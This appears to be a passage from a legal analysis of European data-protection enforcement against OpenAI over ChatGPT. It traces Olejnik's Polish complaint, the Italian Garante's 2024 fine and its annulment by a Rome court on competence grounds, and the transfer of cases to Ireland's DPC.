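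Gawronski proposed a filter on ChatGPT's output that would compare answers with a database of known errors and correct them before the user saw them. OpenAI could already block a name, so it was able to intervene at this stage. Gawronski's model for the filter was a feature of Google's chatbot Bard that let users check an answer against Google's search results. The comparison is imperfect because that feature flagged doubtful statements but did not correct them.

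A filter would have to recognise the false claim in any wording, and it would not stop ChatGPT from inventing a new paper later. But Gawronski accepted that the accuracy principle is not absolute and thought OpenAI should at least correct the errors that people report. This seems a reasonable minimum, because OpenAI would have a specific statement to fix and would not have to check everything ChatGPT might write about everyone.

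Blocking Olejnik's name was not an adequate substitute for correcting the error. It would have stopped ChatGPT from repeating the error, but also from saying anything true about his work, which is a real drawback for a researcher. The data would also have stayed in the model, so Gawronski called the block a restriction of processing rather than an erasure. OpenAI could point out that the accuracy principle allows a company to either erase or correct false data. The Garante's order of 11 April 2023, a week before OpenAI's second reply, also accepted erasure where correction was technically impossible. But Olejnik had asked for a correction, not blocking or erasure.

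Canadian regulators have since criticised OpenAI on the same point. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada opened an investigation in April 2023, also after a complaint. According to Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws*, the regulators found that ChatGPT had produced inaccurate statements about people and that Canadians faced obstacles when they tried to correct their data. The finding shows that Olejnik's experience was not unusual, although it does not interpret the GDPR.

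### No published decision in Poland

In May 2025 Mirosław Wróblewski, by then the UODO's president, said in an interview that a decision was weeks away (Newman, 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*). The UODO evidently still considered itself able to decide the case, even though OpenAI's main establishment had been in Ireland for 15 months.

No decision appears to be public as of December 2026. The Personal Data Protection Office's summary of its work in 2025, *Report on the activities of the President* (2026), does not mention OpenAI, and neither do the headlines from mid-January to late October 2026 in its *News and events*.

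The UODO may still have decided the case without announcing it. It issued 2,020 decisions on individual complaints in 2025 but published only 337 announcements on all subjects, so most of its decisions are not publicized. It would be unusual, however, for the office not to announce a ruling on ChatGPT after it had announced the case and its president had told a journalist that the decision was coming.

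## How the cases moved to Ireland

In May 2025, when the UODO's president spoke of a coming decision, OpenAI already had a lead authority in Dublin. The GDPR has no rule on what happens to a national investigation if the company sets up in another EU country before the investigation ends. Italy's Garante thought it could still decide part of its case and fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome held that the whole case belonged in Ireland.

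### From a registered company to an establishment

OpenAI founded its Dublin subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Ltd, on 24 March 2023. According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the DPC formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. OpenAI therefore had no lead authority for almost eleven months after founding the subsidiary.

Registering a company is not enough to create a main establishment, as the authorities had agreed in the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019). The establishment must be real and lasting, and the company has to prove that it is. Otherwise companies could choose their regulator by moving an office on paper.

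OpenAI told the Garante that in February 2024 OpenAI Ireland became the contracting party for users in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), and the controller or processor of their data. A new privacy policy took effect the same day. OpenAI had dated the policy 15 December 2023, before the Garante issued formal charges on 26 January 2024, so the timing was probably not a response to those charges.

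Two days before the DPC's recognition, the EDPB settled a related question in its *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024). The CNIL had asked whether a company's European headquarters automatically counts as its main establishment. The EDPB answered that it counts only if it decides why and how the company processes personal data and has the power to put those decisions into effect. If people outside the EU take the decisions, the company has no main establishment and the one-stop-shop should not apply. The company bears the burden of proof. It can point to its privacy policy or its records of processing, but the authorities may ask for more evidence and may disagree.

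This test could be difficult for OpenAI, which is headquartered in San Francisco and trained GPT-3 in the United States. A company can sign contracts with European users without deciding what goes into the training data. But the EDPB was writing about companies with establishments in several EU countries, and it expressly set aside those with only one. The Tribunale di Roma classed OpenAI Ireland as a single establishment. It relied on the DPC's recognition, which the Garante had also accepted, and did not examine who makes the decisions about ChatGPT.

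A single establishment may still have to meet the test. The EDPB wrote in its conclusions, without qualification, that the one-stop-shop "can only apply" if an establishment in the EU takes the decisions.

### What happens to a case that is already open

In April 2019 the French and Swedish authorities asked the EDPB when an authority's competence becomes fixed. They suggested several moments, from the arrival of a complaint to the final decision. The EDPB chose the final decision. If a company creates its first EU establishment before then, "every pending proceeding" moves to that country's authority.

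The EDPB had practical reasons for this choice. It is fairly easy to tell whether an authority has made a final decision, so there is less risk that two authorities claim the lead or that neither does. The new lead authority can also enforce its decision more easily because the company has an office on its territory. The first authority can still object to the new lead's draft decision, its earlier measures remain valid, and the new lead can use its evidence.

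The EDPB's opinion left room for argument about completed infringements, which it did not address separately. It said the questions "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". A continuing infringement is a single act or omission that lasts for some time, and a continuous one is a series of similar acts. Failing to report a data breach within 72 hours is arguably neither, because the infringement is complete once the deadline has passed.

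The taskforce used the same wording in its May 2024 report. In a footnote quoted in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), it wrote that authorities should hand their open cases to the lead authority if the infringement had a "continuing or continuous nature". This could mean that national authorities were free to keep their other cases, and the Garante acted on that view five months later.

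### The Garante's decision of November 2024

By the time OpenAI answered the Garante's charges in March 2024, the DPC was its lead authority. The Garante nonetheless decided on 2 November 2024 that it could punish every infringement completed before 15 February 2024. It found five:

| Infringement | Completed on | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| No proof that OpenAI had chosen a legal basis for training before the launch | 30 November 2022 | €9,000,000 for the first three rows together |
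| Inadequate privacy information | 30 November 2022 | (included above) |
| No age checks | 30 November 2022 | (included above) |
| Failure to report the March 2023 data breach to the Garante | 23 March 2023 | €320,000 |
| Failure to run the media campaign as ordered | 15 May 2023 | €5,680,000 |

On legal basis, the Garante found only that OpenAI could not prove it had settled on a basis for training in time. It did not decide that legitimate interests was the wrong basis. It treated the choice of basis and ChatGPT's false statements about people as continuing matters, and sent those parts of the file to the DPC. The fine therefore did not cover two of the main questions the authorities had raised in 2023.

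The finding on privacy information was more substantial. Until 30 March 2023 OpenAI's privacy policy was available only in English, and people could not easily read it before signing up. It did not tell non-users that OpenAI trained its models on information about them. OpenAI told users that it might use their data to "improve" its services, which the Garante considered too vague to describe training a language model. OpenAI pointed to more than 170 posts, research papers and other documents it had published since 2016. The Garante replied that ordinary people had no reason to look for them.

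The total fine was about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023. The Garante took into account that ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and that the training data might include information about almost anyone in the country. It also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, to tell people how to object to the use of their data or have it erased. OpenAI could have settled the case by paying half the fine within 60 days.

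The Garante said that the first three infringements were complete on launch day, but when it calculated the fine, it wrote that they had lasted until 30 March 2023. An omission that lasts four months looks like a continuing infringement under the EDPB's definition. The Garante could answer that the omission had at least ended well before February 2024.

### The Rome judgment

OpenAI challenged the fine and the campaign on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 Judge Damiana Colla annulled the whole decision on the first ground alone, that the Garante no longer had the competence to make it.

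As the GDPR does not cover a change of establishment mid-case, the Tribunale di Roma turned to Opinion 8/2019. The judge acknowledged that the opinion is not legislation but treated it as an authoritative guide. She accepted that the Garante had lawfully begun its sanction procedure in January 2024, but found that, because it had not yet made a final decision, it should have handed the case over as soon as the DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland in February.

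#### The Garante's two arguments

The Garante argued that Opinion 8/2019 applied only to continuing and continuous infringements. The judge replied that the opinion's use of the word "mainly" ruled this out. She took the EDPB to mean only that a company is more likely to change its establishment during a long infringement than a short one.

She also thought the Garante's distinction would work badly in practice. It is not always clear whether an infringement is continuing, so companies and authorities could not be sure which authority was competent. A court would have to examine the infringement itself before it knew whether the authority had been entitled to examine it. Two authorities could also end up with parts of the same case, as had happened here.

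The Garante also argued that the law in force at the time of the infringements should apply, and that OpenAI had no lead authority at that time. OpenAI relied on the same legal maxim, *tempus regit actum* (roughly, "the time governs the act"), to reach the opposite result, arguing that the relevant act was the Garante's decision of November 2024. The judge considered the Garante's argument irrelevant because the only change during the case was one of fact, not law: OpenAI now had an establishment in the EU.

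#### Exceptions

The judge considered the exceptions for purely local cases, urgent measures and cases that the lead authority decides not to handle. She found that none applied, but did not go through the five infringements one by one. She also cited two rulings of Italy's highest court, which had upheld the Garante's powers where an Italian company or a stable organisation in Italy was involved. OpenAI had neither, but this distinction adds little to her reasoning, because the same was true in January 2024, when she accepted that the Garante could act.

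#### What the court left undecided

The judge did not rule on the other nine grounds, so the judgment does not settle whether the GDPR applied to ChatGPT from launch day, whether OpenAI committed any of the five infringements, or whether the fine was too high. Each side had to pay its own costs, partly because the legal questions were new.

### Objections and a possible appeal

The court's reading fits the text of Opinion 8/2019 better than the Garante's does. The EDPB wrote of "every pending proceeding" and chose the final decision as its test because it is simple to apply. But the Garante's position was not far-fetched. The EDPB said it referred to continuing infringements because an infringement must last for some time if the establishment is to change in the meantime. This suggests that the EDPB had not thought much about completed infringements. The taskforce's footnote, which the court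 did not discuss, also supports the Garante. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) grants that the Garante's position had an "internal logic", although it presents the judgment as part of a consistent line of case law.

OpenAI had reported the data breach to the DPC and not to the Garante. If the ruling led the DPC to take over this part of the case, the DPC would be in the odd position of deciding whether OpenAI broke the law by reporting the breach to it alone.

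The media campaign is a harder case for the court. The Garante had ordered OpenAI to inform the Italian public through Italian media, so OpenAI's failure to do so arguably affected only people in Italy. That is close to the exception for local cases, and this infringement accounted for more than a third of the fine. But before keeping the case, the Garante would have had to inform the DPC under Article 56(3) and let it decide whether to take over, and nothing in the judgment suggests that the Garante did so.

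The Cross-Border Data Forum's commentator, writing before the court had published its reasons, was more concerned about the outcome. He had questioned the size of the fine, which was not far below the €20 million penalty for the facial recognition company Clearview AI, but thought the underlying infringements were hard to dispute.

The Garante received the ruling on 19 March 2026 and could not yet say whether it would appeal, because it had not seen the reasons. It does not appear to have announced an appeal since. ADVANT Nctm did not mention one in its note of 17 June and expected the DPC to take up the merits.

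### Which other authorities gave up their cases

The judge at the Tribunale di Roma supported her conclusion by writing that some other authorities had opened cases on the same conduct, then declined competence and sent their files to the DPC. She did not name them, and referred only to three exhibits that OpenAI had submitted, numbered 21, 74 and 75. The AEPD, the CNIL or the German authorities may be among those that sent files, which would help explain why they have published no findings, but the judgment does not confirm this.

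The UODO did not fit this pattern, at least as of May 2025, when its president still expected to issue a decision within weeks. Another authority may not have fit it either. The Cross-Border Data Forum's commentator recalls a call shortly after the Italian fine in which a representative of another authority, which he leaves unnamed, said its decision on OpenAI was ready for publication.

If the UODO shared the Garante's view of completed infringements, it could perhaps have kept Olejnik's complaint about the incomplete answers OpenAI gave in spring 2023. His complaint about false statements would have been harder to keep, because the Garante regarded inaccuracy as a continuing infringement and passed it to Dublin. The Rome judgment does not bind the UODO, but OpenAI could use the same argument against a Polish decision.

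### A complaint sent from Vienna to Dublin

A complaint in Austria shows how a transfer works in practice. noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, complained that ChatGPT processed inaccurate personal data and that people could not get access to the data it held about them. It filed the complaint with the Austrian authority, the DSB, after OpenAI Ireland had gained recognition, so there was no earlier period for the authorities to argue over. The main steps appear in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, an online log of the case:

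- 29 April 2024: noyb files the complaint.
- 23 May 2024: The DSB tries to arrange a settlement with OpenAI. It says that if this fails, it will send the complaint to Ireland.
- 13 June 2024: The DSB asks noyb to clarify its request not to apply the one-stop-shop.
- 22 June 2024: OpenAI answers the request for access. noyb considers the answer incomplete.
- 22 July 2024: The DSB gives noyb two weeks to respond on the settlement.
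- 5 August 2024: noyb responds with objections on both procedure and substance.
- 6 September 2024: The DSB concludes that the case is not for it alone to decide.
- 20 January 2025: The DPC passes the complaint to one of its complaint-handling units.

The complaint took almost nine months to reach the people in Dublin who would handle it. More than four of those months came after the DSB had reached its view on jurisdiction. In December 2025 noyb still listed the case as pending, with no further entries.

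### What the DPC has done since

The DPC now has noyb's complaint, the Garante's files on accuracy and legitimate interests, and whatever the unnamed authorities sent. Little is public about what it has done with them.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) does much of its work on AI through what it calls supervision. Its report on this work from 2021 to 2025, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), describes a voluntary process in which the DPC discusses a product with the company before any personal data is processed. The aim is to find serious risks before the product reaches the European market. Supervision is separate from a formal inquiry, in which the DPC investigates whether a company has broken the law and can then propose a fine to the other authorities.

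It is unclear whether the DPC has opened a formal inquiry into OpenAI. ADVANT Nctm wrote in June 2026 that the DPC would "presumably" address the Italian allegations, which suggests the firm knew of no inquiry. noyb's case is with a complaint-handling unit, which does not in itself mean the DPC has opened an inquiry.

The DPC has gotten other AI companies to change their practices without fining them. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta agreed in June 2024 to pause its plans to train models on Europeans' public posts, and resumed almost a year later with better notices and a better way to object. In August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. In both cases the DPC could still influence what the company did next. The Garante's findings concern what OpenAI failed to do in 2022 and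 2023, so resolving them requires a decision on past conduct, which voluntary supervision does not provide. Canadian regulators, by contrast, reached findings on ChatGPT in May 2026.
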